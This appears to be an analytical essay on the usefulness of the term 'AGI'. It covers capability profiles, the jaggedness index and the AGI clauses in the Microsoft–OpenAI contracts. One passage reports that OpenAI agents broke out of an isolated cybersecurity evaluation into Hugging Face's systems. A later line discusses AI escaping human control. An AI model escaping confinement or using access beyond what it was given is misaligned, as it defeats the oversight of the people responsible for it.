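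The economist Basil Halperin prefers to watch real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, so if investors expected 10% growth, real rates would be close to 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. Astra added very little to it. He also pointed Roytburg to a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of just over 0.1 percentage points when companies released major models.

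Investors' quiet reaction is weaker evidence than it looks. Roytburg points out that they may not have believed Huang, or may have already priced in AGI. In either case, their reaction wouldn't show what would happen if a company built AGI and people believed it.

The speed of adoption challenges the diffusion argument more directly. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT has a billion users, and he thought perhaps a third of Americans use it every week. Many of them may only be using it in place of a search engine, which does little to change how a firm works. His account of how AI connects to other software matters more. For the past two years, an AI could usually operate a program only if someone had written a connector for it, and many programs offer no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. That would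 remove some of the slow, custom work that made decades seem a reasonable estimate for diffusion.

Brockman, who is selling the product, concedes that companies still need ways to limit, oversee and track what such a system does. Halperin's experience suggests that the technology still needs a lot of improvement. GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify at his request, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

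Much depends on how long AI takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss a lead of a few months over China because they expect this to take decades. Six months is 2.5% of a twenty-year process but 25% of a two-year one, and a government could reasonably care about a lead that large.

AI that helps with AI research could also weaken the argument, by producing new capabilities faster than institutions can absorb them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company's Claude model can match many professional software engineers, including some of Anthropic's own, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*. Narayanan and Kapoor recognized in 2025 that AI was already automating part of AI research, but they expected computing costs and the need for real-world data to slow any feedback loop. They added "We could be wrong about this" and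 called for early warning systems. They don't think a definition of AGI would provide early warning, because AGI could arrive long before or long after AI that improves itself.

The distinction between capability and power became harder to maintain in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation might have stopped the agents. But nobody had decided to give them access to another company's systems. If an AI is good enough at finding holes in its confinement, it can gain power that people did not choose to give it.

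These developments are stronger evidence against the prediction of slow change than against the claim about AGI. An employer facing rapid adoption needs to know that models can now operate office software, and a security agency needs to know that models can escape from a test environment. Neither fact follows from an announcement of AGI, and both were worth acting on without one.

### A word that worked better from a distance

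In *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point* (2026), Toner argues that the term is now of little use for communication, though she says it "had a good run". She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all AI was narrow, those ideas were all far off in roughly the same direction, so people could talk about AGI without choosing a definition. Current systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

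Toner thinks the term "AGI" had stopped being useful by late 2022, because the first ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways. Three people can now discuss AGI without noticing that one means o3 with its tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

Several leaders of AI companies have reached a similar view. In August 2025, CNBC asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-5 brought AGI closer, and he called AGI "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). Daniela Amodei told CNBC in January 2026 that AI had already surpassed the human level by some definitions, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). She added that Claude still can't do many things people can, and that the concept of AGI might be "just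 outdated" (quoted at greater length in Briefly). Brockman recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said it "hasn't played out like that at all".

These people know the systems well, so their agreement is some evidence for their view. But they also have an interest in it, because a company that has promised AGI is harder to hold to that promise if the term has no specific meaning. Despite his doubts, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era at Astra's launch.

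Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. Someone who sets out from far away knows where they are going, and only needs to decide which part of the Bay Area they meant once they get close. Confusion about AGI therefore doesn't by itself show that the idea is incoherent, since a coherent idea can also become ambiguous as one approaches it.

A forum post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes the same point using a holiday in New York as its example, and treats the ambiguity as a sign of progress. One reader replied that Christians might disagree over whether the Second Coming had happened, but that this would only show that the prediction was too loose to have a probability in the first place. The objection is a good one because people disagree about ideas that were never clear as well as about destinations they have nearly reached,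 so disagreement alone is poor evidence that AGI is close.

Irving's comparison defends the past use of the term "AGI" better than its present use. Toner already accepts that the term was useful in the past, and she could reply that people now need something more specific, as a driver who has reached the Bay Area needs a street address.

### One trigger for several dangers

Using one word for several things does the most harm when an action depends on that word. Suppose, with invented figures, that one AI capability becomes dangerous in year 1, a second in year 4 and a third in year 15. A government wants to introduce safeguards when AI becomes dangerous, but its law has a single trigger for all three.

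| The trigger requires | Takes effect | First capability | Second capability | Third capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Year 15 | 14 years late | 11 years late | On time |
| Any two | Year 4 | 3 years late | On time | 11 years early |
| Any one | Year 1 | On time | 3 years early | 14 years early |

The best trigger depends on how harmful it is to act late compared with acting early. Let one year of needless precaution count as 1 unit of harm, and one year without a necessary safeguard as k units. The strictest trigger then does 25k units of harm in total, the middle one 3k + 11, and the loosest one 17. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the middle trigger does the least harm, at 14 units. If a late year is more than twice as harmful as an early one, the loosest trigger does the least. A government that fears a catastrophe would therefore act in year 1 and impose 14 years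 of rules against a danger that did not yet exist.

Three separate triggers avoid this choice, provided that someone can measure each capability. The measurements can be rough. If being a year early is as bad as being a year late, each trigger could be off by four years and the total error would be 12 years, still less than with the best single trigger. Some AI companies' safety policies already set separate thresholds for separate dangers.

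The result depends on the capabilities arriving far apart. If they arrived in years 4, 5 and 6, a single trigger set in any of those years would be wrong by at most two years, and one milestone would be enough.

### The replacements need definitions too

Toner finds that people mostly use "AGI" to make one of two predictions: that the world will change abruptly at some point, or that AI still has a long way to go. For an abrupt change, she recommends naming the development that would cause it and explaining why. Her four examples are more specific than AGI, but each leaves something to settle:

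| Milestone | What could follow, according to Toner | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | An intelligence explosion, with AI building ever better AI | Whether people may still choose the questions or approve the spending |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive, irrecoverable job loss | Which new tasks count, and how much training is allowed |
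| Self-sufficient AI, which needs no humans for energy or chips | AI could dispense with people | How much human help disqualifies it |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people should treat it | What evidence of consciousness would be enough |

OpenAI has tried to replace AGI with something more specific. In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying the company would "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". An "AI research intern" was to come first, in 2026. TechRadar had to guess what this meant and told readers to think of ChatGPT with added functionality.

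In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage. OpenAI used the term for a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

OpenAI wrote the definition of the narrower milestone and then judged its own system against it, so the conflict of interest remained. But the definition gave outsiders something specific to dispute. They can ask how long the tasks were and how often a person stepped in, and OpenAI's records could answer both questions. Outsiders can't check whether Astra is AGI in the same way, because Brockman never said what he meant by the term.

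Toner suggests that people who want to say AI has a long way to go should use "superintelligence", which she admits is just as fuzzy but describes something still far off. A reader of her post doubted that this would last, because misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX soon replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their third-quarter earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. About a month before the calls, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to make the same change. The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". If the new usage spreads, "superintelligence" will cover today's products as well as the distant possibility, which is what went wrong with AGI.

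Toner also recommends vivid examples, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. People could easily agree on whether that had happened. The example conveys the scale of change that some people expect, but by the time anyone observed such growth, it would be too late to plan.

### AGI as a goal for research

A vague milestone can also do harm long before any system reaches it, by influencing what researchers try to build. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they believe pursuing AGI makes worse.

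The first trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they have the same aim because they use the same word. The second is bad science, because researchers with a loose enough goal can interpret almost any result as progress and never have to count one as failure. The third is treating the choice of goal as purely technical, although any account of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. Money and prestige may also lead researchers to choose goals with little merit, such as the top score on a popular benchmark.

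Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the fifth trap "generality debt". Researchers who describe a system as general can put off deciding what it is for, but someone has to decide later, when it takes more work. The paper lists eight senses of "generality" in machine learning, which include handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and doing things people find surprising. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which don't exist for a system meant to work in any environment. The last trap is exclusion, because AGI research needs so much computing power that even leading universities can't keep up, and the people whose lives AI would change have little say in its direction.

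They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For instance, computing power could go to a range of projects instead of mostly to AGI.

Most of these problems existed before AGI became popular. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that AGI aggravates them, but they argue from examples and don't measure by how much. Their advice is also hard to reconcile with the goal they propose if the field must have a single overarching one. That goal, "the support and benefit of human beings", is less specific than any definition of AGI. OpenAI already says its AGI will benefit all humanity, so the phrase would not constrain AI companies very much.

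Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether better definitions could avoid the traps. They credit the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks that others had mixed together, and they admit they can't rule out that such efforts will succeed. They still reject AGI as a goal, mainly because people embrace it in the hope of a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific aims. That is a reason not to organise research around AGI, but it is a much weaker objection to an evaluator using a graded scale to describe one system and publishing the system's weaknesses next to the grade.

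## The case for a minimum level plus a capability profile

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose combining a grade with a list of weaknesses in this way. They would keep AGI as the name for a minimum level of general ability and publish a capability profile alongside it. The profile gives a separate score for each ability or task and shows where a system exceeds that minimum. On this view, uneven capabilities change what AGI should mean but don't make the term useless.

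### From levels to a floor

The approach began with Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), whose *Levels of AGI* reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that some covered how many things a system could do but not how well it did them. Their scale rates performance and generality separately. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, so they call it superhuman but narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging", meaning equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. The current version of the scale also has an "exceptional" level between "expert" and "superhuman", for systems that perform at least as well as 99% of skilled adults.

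Competing definitions of AGI fit at different levels of this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to the emerging level, Legg's to the competent level, and the one in OpenAI's Charter is closest to the exceptional level. The scale partly answers Toner's complaint that listeners can't tell what a speaker means by AGI, because a speaker who says "competent AGI" has ruled out most of the other meanings.

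To earn a grade, a system must meet that grade's standard on "most" cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI* doesn't list the tasks or specify how many count as most. It suggests a very high share, but below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a minimum level of general ability, with some abilities rising above it. A system whose minimum level is competent might write software like an expert and do mathematics better than anyone. Both the minimum level and the stronger abilities matter, because two systems with the same minimum could be useful or dangerous in quite different ways.

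The two papers treat the minimum level slightly differently. Under the 2023 rule, a system could fail completely at a few tasks and still reach the level. The 2026 paper at one point equates AGI with a minimum level "across all skills". In the first section's invented example of five abilities, that difference alone delayed AGI by ten years. Defining AGI as a minimum level therefore doesn't settle when it arrives unless the definition also states how many weak areas a system may have.

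### Choosing what goes into the profile

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list from which an evaluator could build a profile:

| What the profile covers | Whom it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory | Researchers and companies tracking progress towards AGI | May miss skills that humans lack, and may not predict performance at real work |
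| Practical skills, such as writing and coding | People choosing a model, and companies designing products | Official lists of work skills run from 232 entries to about 14,000, and a short selection may be arbitrary |
| Deployed impacts, meaning the tasks people actually use AI for | Policymakers | Available only after people have adopted the AI, and the value of each task changes |

An employer and a psychologist can therefore use different profiles of the same model. The ten domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are a cognitive profile. Morris and colleagues think that profiles of skills or impacts may work better for predicting effects on jobs.

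### The jaggedness index

A profile needs a common scale, because marks in a mathematics competition and percentages on a puzzle test are not comparable. Morris and colleagues compare each result with how people do on the same task. They subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

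A model with a z-score of 0 matches the average person in the comparison group. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z-score of 1 beats about 84% of that group. A vastly superhuman result could outweigh the rest of the profile, and a task that no human can do could make the score infinite. The paper therefore clips the scores, so that with a limit of 3, scores above 3 count as 3 and scores below −3 count as −3.

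The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. For N tasks with clipped scores z₁ to z_N and mean m, it is:

J = √{[(z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²] / N}

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. The tests are AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians that is marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, an early set of Chollet's visual puzzles.

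| | AIME score | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 z-score | Mean z-score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.96 marks above the human average, which gives a z-score of 1.99 when divided by 3.5. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. The index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro because the newer model's z-score was 1.49 higher on the puzzles, its weaker area, but only 0.30 higher in mathematics. The mean z-score also rose, so Gemini 3 Pro was both more capable and more even on these two tests.

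This doesn't establish that Google's models are becoming more even in general. The example compares only two models, and the choice of tasks can reverse the result. Suppose we added an invented third test on which both models scored −2. The index would then rise from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one, because the newer model's strengths would have improved while this weakness stayed the same. Morris and colleagues call their example simplified and offer it only to illustrate the method.

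The choice of human comparison group also affects the indices. The example compares the models with experts on mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. Most ordinary adults would do very badly at AIME, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 if compared with them. The indices would then change to 2.01 and 1.26, even though the models were the same.

A system with full marks on both tests would still look uneven, with z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, only because the puzzle test leaves less room above the human average.

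The index is also incomplete without the level, because it measures only how even a system's scores are. A system that scored −3 on every task would have an index of 0, the same as one that scored +3 on every task. A buyer who saw only the index couldn't tell which system was hopeless at everything and which would outperform almost everyone.

Another problem is that the index treats distances between scores as meaningful. In a 2026 forum post, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmarks may show which model is better without showing by how much. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would be transformative. A z-score rises by one when a model moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th, and also when it moves from about the 98th to the 99.9th, though the two improvements may differ greatly in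 practice.

These problems affect the single number much more than the profile. Readers of the separate scores can see which task's score changed and which people the evaluator chose for comparison.

### Will even systems replace workers more suddenly?

Morris and colleagues suggest, without offering data, that the shape of a capability profile could help predict AI's effect on jobs. They hypothesize that very uneven systems tend to complement workers, because people remain valuable wherever the AI is weak. A more even system might have little effect until it became better value than human labour, and might then replace people quickly and on a large scale.

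Some arithmetic shows why it's plausible. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that must all go right, and errors on different tasks are independent. An uneven system that succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine tasks but 10% of the time on the tenth would complete the job only about 9% of the time. If a person reliably did the tenth task, the pair would succeed about 91% of the time, so the person would be well worth hiring. A system that succeeds 70% of the time on every task would complete the job only about 3% of the time, but this would rise to 35% if it succeeded at 90% per task, and to 74% at 97% per task. Steady improvement on each task could therefore rapidly increase how often the system completes the whole job.

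Two economic models support parts of this reasoning. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), firms can hand AI a whole chain of connected tasks at once instead of one task at a time. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts almost no adoption until the risk-adjusted cost of AI falls below the cost of a worker, and rapid change after that. These predictions are theoretical, however, and the second model also predicts jumps in adoption when AI becomes cheaper or receives a new safety certificate, even if its capabilities remain just as uneven.

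Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks it used to fail. They gave 41 language models work drawn from more than 6,000 job tasks in a US government database, and asked people with experience of that work whether a manager would accept the results without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across many tasks at once, like a rising tide.

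This makes sudden jumps in ability look less likely, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis about jobs. The evaluators judged separate tasks, not whole jobs, and gradual improvement can still cross a threshold. If recent progress continued, which Mertens and colleagues treat as a fast scenario, models would succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. A model would then finish the ten-task job between 28% and 74% of the time. The study also excluded purely physical work and tasks that GPT-4 rated as likely to benefit little from AI, so it missed many of the weak areas where people might remain necessary.

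### Does a rising floor warn of dangerous peaks?

The other main hypothesis in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness* is that a rise in a system's general level might be a sign that dangerous abilities are becoming more likely, before anyone finds a specific one. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes a combination of reasoning, practical planning and specialist knowledge.

This approach works only if general and specialised abilities rise together, and to some extent they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how models rank on 17 tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation between tests is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 for tests from different categories.

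The link between a model's general level and its individual capabilities may be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single general factor could explain 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share was 64% for models released from September 2024, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning. If this continued, a model's general level would be a poorer guide to its particular strengths. But the later group contained only four models, and 64% is still slightly above the 40% to 60% that is typical of tests on people.

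AI capabilities can be both highly correlated and uneven. The *ADELE technical blog*, by researchers who rate AI on predefined scales of ability, calls it inconsistent to hold that models have only one to three underlying abilities and are also jagged. But the correlations compare models with each other, while Morris and colleagues compare models with people. If every new model were better than the last at both mathematics and reading clocks, the correlation could be perfect even if the models were far above people in mathematics and far below them at reading clocks.

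A high minimum level is only an indirect warning of danger. Morris and colleagues themselves caution that anyone who tracks only the minimum could be surprised by a capability far above it. Specific dangers still need their own tests, and the capability profile can include the results.

They also suggest that an uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, because it depends on people to do what it can't. The same system could be more prone to accidents if it had great technical skill but little common sense. A regulator therefore couldn't tell whether a falling index was good or bad news without knowing which danger it was supposed to track.

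### Profiles of 2026 models

Morris and colleagues leave measuring particular models to others. The most ambitious recent attempt is *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wrote in late August 2026, just before Astra's release. The paper estimates four abilities for AI models and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

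| Ability | Position of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long, independent tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because no leading model had taken the tests that best define this ability |

This looks like a minimum level with higher abilities in some areas, but the estimates are fragile. The policy lab had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test and test taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different versions of the four abilities. The researchers then added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models were still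 worse than the average person at abstract puzzles.

The lead in science also means less than it seems. On one test, about hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 81%, while specialists with doctorates in the field scored 43%. The policy lab attributes such gaps mainly to models' ability to recall material from across a whole subject, rather than skill at doing science.

More complete profiles will take a lot of new testing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the jaggedness paper, proposes measuring ten mental faculties. AI systems and a representative sample of adults would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. So far the paper's only profiles are of imaginary systems, and it finds large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition.

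Some of AI's weakest areas may lie in those gaps. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI seems to struggle to learn from experience. A profile built from existing tests would probably give too much space to mathematics and coding, and could make a system's minimum level look higher than it is.

Some unevenness is too fine for any practical profile to show. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, notes that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A change of wording or formatting may be enough to cause the error. So a lawyer can't tell from a model's high score for legal knowledge whether a particular answer is right.

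A model's performance can also vary with its settings. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites research in which models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness fell when its reasoning effort went from "none" to "low". Evaluators would have to state the settings for every entry in the profile.

### What a profile cannot settle

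Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, but they concede that it may be temporary. A sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. The policy lab's main forecast is that AI will reach the level of domain experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027, with an uncertainty of several years. If the weak areas did catch up, a level alone would describe AI fairly well and profiles would matter less, although people would still need profiles to find out that the weak areas had caught up.

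The index would be a poor guide to unevenness among superhuman abilities, because a model that had reached the limit of 3 on every task would score 0 even if it were slightly superhuman at some tasks and immensely so at others. Tests that have become too easy also hide differences between models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that the five best models on a popular coding test were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, while their scores on a science test still varied by 9.1 points.

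A more lasting objection is that choosing the tasks and the human comparison group brings back the dispute the profile was meant to avoid. Google DeepMind researchers have used different groups. *Levels of AGI* would compare a translation system with people who speak both languages. Burnell and colleagues prefer adults with at least a secondary education, most of whom couldn't translate the text at all. A mediocre translation system could rank below the median of the first group and near the top of the second.

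Borrowing established tests from psychology doesn't remove the problem, since they may measure something different in machines than in people. Aguilera Briones therefore wants evaluators to disclose such choices, even though the underlying theory was not developed to judge AI.

But a disagreement about a profile does less damage than one about a single verdict. A reader who rejects the memory test can ignore that score and still use the one for coding. If the only result is "AGI" or "not AGI", a dispute over one ability can put the whole answer in doubt.

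Some decisions, though, need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a payment is due or whether a company has met a legal duty. A capability profile could be turned into a rule for making them. Burnell and colleagues describe systems that score above the human median in all ten faculties, and two parties could agree to call such a system AGI. They would then have to decide whether nine faculties were enough, what to do about a faculty that had no test, and who would run the other tests. The resulting rule would be another definition of AGI, but one whose terms an outside evaluator could check.

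## AGI as a trigger in contracts and company commitments

Microsoft and OpenAI relied on a yes-or-no rule about AGI for almost seven years. When they became partners in July 2019, they agreed that Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, so a judgement that a system was AGI could end part of a relationship worth billions of dollars. They changed the rule at least twice and dropped it in April 2026. The contracts are confidential, but the companies' announcements and several leaks show roughly how each version worked.

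### A decision for OpenAI's board

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in return for access to its technology. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit that wanted AGI to benefit everyone, and The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that OpenAI insisted on the AGI condition. OpenAI's announcement said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

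OpenAI's public definition of AGI, set out in its Charter, was based on autonomy and economically valuable work. VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI's website in 2023, the six members of the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI.

Economists who study contracts distinguish between what the parties can observe and what they can verify, meaning prove to a third party such as a judge. A court can enforce a condition only if it is verifiable. A landlord and a tenant may both know that a flat is gloomy, but a lease that lowers the rent "if the flat is gloomy" would be very hard to enforce. A lease that lowers the rent if the heating fails for three days is much easier to enforce, because a repair record can settle the matter.

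The Charter's definition does badly by this standard. A judge would have to decide which jobs to count, how to weight them and how much human supervision an "autonomous" system may need. Honest expert witnesses could disagree about all three.

When the parties to a contract can't write a verifiable condition, they can still specify who decides whether it has been met. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this idea in the 1980s, arguing that the right to decide matters most where a contract leaves gaps. The early agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave OpenAI the right to decide whether AGI had been achieved. A court could easily verify that OpenAI's board had voted to declare AGI, but it would struggle to judge whether the board was right. Fortune (2025) reports that observers saw this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and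 that Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

### What a threat to declare AGI is worth

A vague clause can be worth money to the party that may invoke it, even if that party hasn't built AGI. Suppose OpenAI declared AGI and Microsoft disputed it. The value of the dispute to OpenAI would be:

V = p × G − c

Here p is OpenAI's chance of winning, G is what it would gain by winning, and c is the cost of fighting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful declaration would save OpenAI $10 billion in payments to Microsoft and a dispute would cost each company $0.5 billion. If the clause is so vague that OpenAI has a 30% chance of winning whatever its systems can do, declaring AGI has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.5, or $2.5 billion. Microsoft would expect to lose $3.5 billion, which is 30% of $10 billion plus its own costs. Both companies would prefer a settlement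 between those two amounts to a fight, so OpenAI could win concessions worth about $3 billion without declaring anything.

A clear clause would change the calculation:

| Clause | Has OpenAI built AGI? | OpenAI's chance of winning | Value of declaring AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | No | 30% | $2.5 billion |
| Vague | Yes | 30% | $2.5 billion |
| Clear | No | 2% | −$0.3 billion |
| Clear | Yes | 98% | $9.3 billion |

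Under the clear clause, OpenAI would lose more than it could expect to gain by falsely declaring AGI, and Microsoft would have little reason to resist a true declaration. Under the vague clause, OpenAI would gain the same amount whether its declaration was true or false. That would be bad for Microsoft if the declaration was false, and if it was true, OpenAI would receive much less than the contract promised.

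A larger potential gain makes the problem worse. A declaration is worth making when p is greater than c/G, which is 5% in this example. If OpenAI stood to gain $100 billion and the cost of a dispute stayed the same, a claim with a 1% chance of success would be worth pursuing.

A dispute would probably have cost OpenAI much more than lawyers' fees, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and money. If losing Microsoft's cooperation cost OpenAI another $4 billion, declaring AGI in the vague case would be worth −$1.5 billion, and Microsoft could ignore the threat. Microsoft also had leverage because in 2025 OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a more conventional company, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. These risks may help explain why OpenAI never used its power to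 declare AGI.

### A test based on profit

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported a much more concrete definition from a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to the passage Willison quotes, which cites documents OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older wording, so a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

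The condition made sense for Microsoft. The early investors had accepted a limit on their returns, and the test protected their access to the technology until OpenAI could pay them in full. But it was a poor measure of intelligence, since narrow products can be hugely profitable too. A system could also meet every other definition of AGI and miss the target if competition from equally good systems drove prices down.

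The profit test was also less precise than its dollar figure suggests. An accountant can verify profits a company has already made, but judging the *ability* to generate them requires forecasting prices, costs and competition. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which is compatible with the profit test if OpenAI was also free to judge that ability.

If the companies had counted only profits already made, the trigger would have come very late. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If it made $10 billion that year and doubled its profit every year after, its total profit would pass $100 billion during 2032. Even with such rapid growth, the trigger's timing would have depended mostly on how long a young company takes to become profitable. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get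 access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. In that case, if AGI had arrived before then, Microsoft would have lost less than the public wording implied.

The restructuring removed the limit on investors' returns in October 2025, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. A test based on the maximum profit due to investors then lost its original purpose. The companies could still have kept the $100 billion figure, but they have not said whether they did.

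### A panel of experts

The new agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI, which would still declare AGI but would need an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) both published the main terms on 28 October under the title *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*.

The agreement also reduced what depended on AGI. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. But several other rights still depended on the panel or on AGI itself. The table compares them with the terms announced in April 2026:

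| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
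| Sale of OpenAI models to developers through other companies' clouds | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Any cloud |

The clause on research methods was the best designed, because it combined a capability trigger with a date. If the panel never met or could not agree, the rights would still end on that date. A dispute could bring the end forward by about five years at most. The announcement gave no such limit for OpenAI's revenue-share payments, so if the panel never verified AGI, OpenAI would apparently have had to keep paying.

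A panel makes it clear who decides, but its members still need a definition to apply. The announcement didn't include one or explain who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or whether the loser could challenge the result. In a joint statement in February 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it remained the same, so the contract did contain a definition, but outsiders couldn't read it.

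If that definition was loose, the choice of experts could have determined the answer. In many commercial arbitrations, each side names one panel member and those two choose a third. If one expert had thought breadth was enough for AGI and another had required lasting memory, the third would have decided the outcome.

Because a panel is usually cheaper than a lawsuit, it would encourage more bad claims unless its experts were much better than a court at rejecting them. In the example where OpenAI stood to gain $10 billion, cutting the cost of a dispute from $0.5 billion to $50 million would make it worthwhile to declare AGI with any chance of success above 0.5%, down from 5%. Embarrassment might deter a company from making a claim it expected to lose, but a definition that let both companies predict the panel's decision would be a better deterrent.

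### Dates in place of AGI

The panel never had to rule on an AGI declaration. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced another amendment in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

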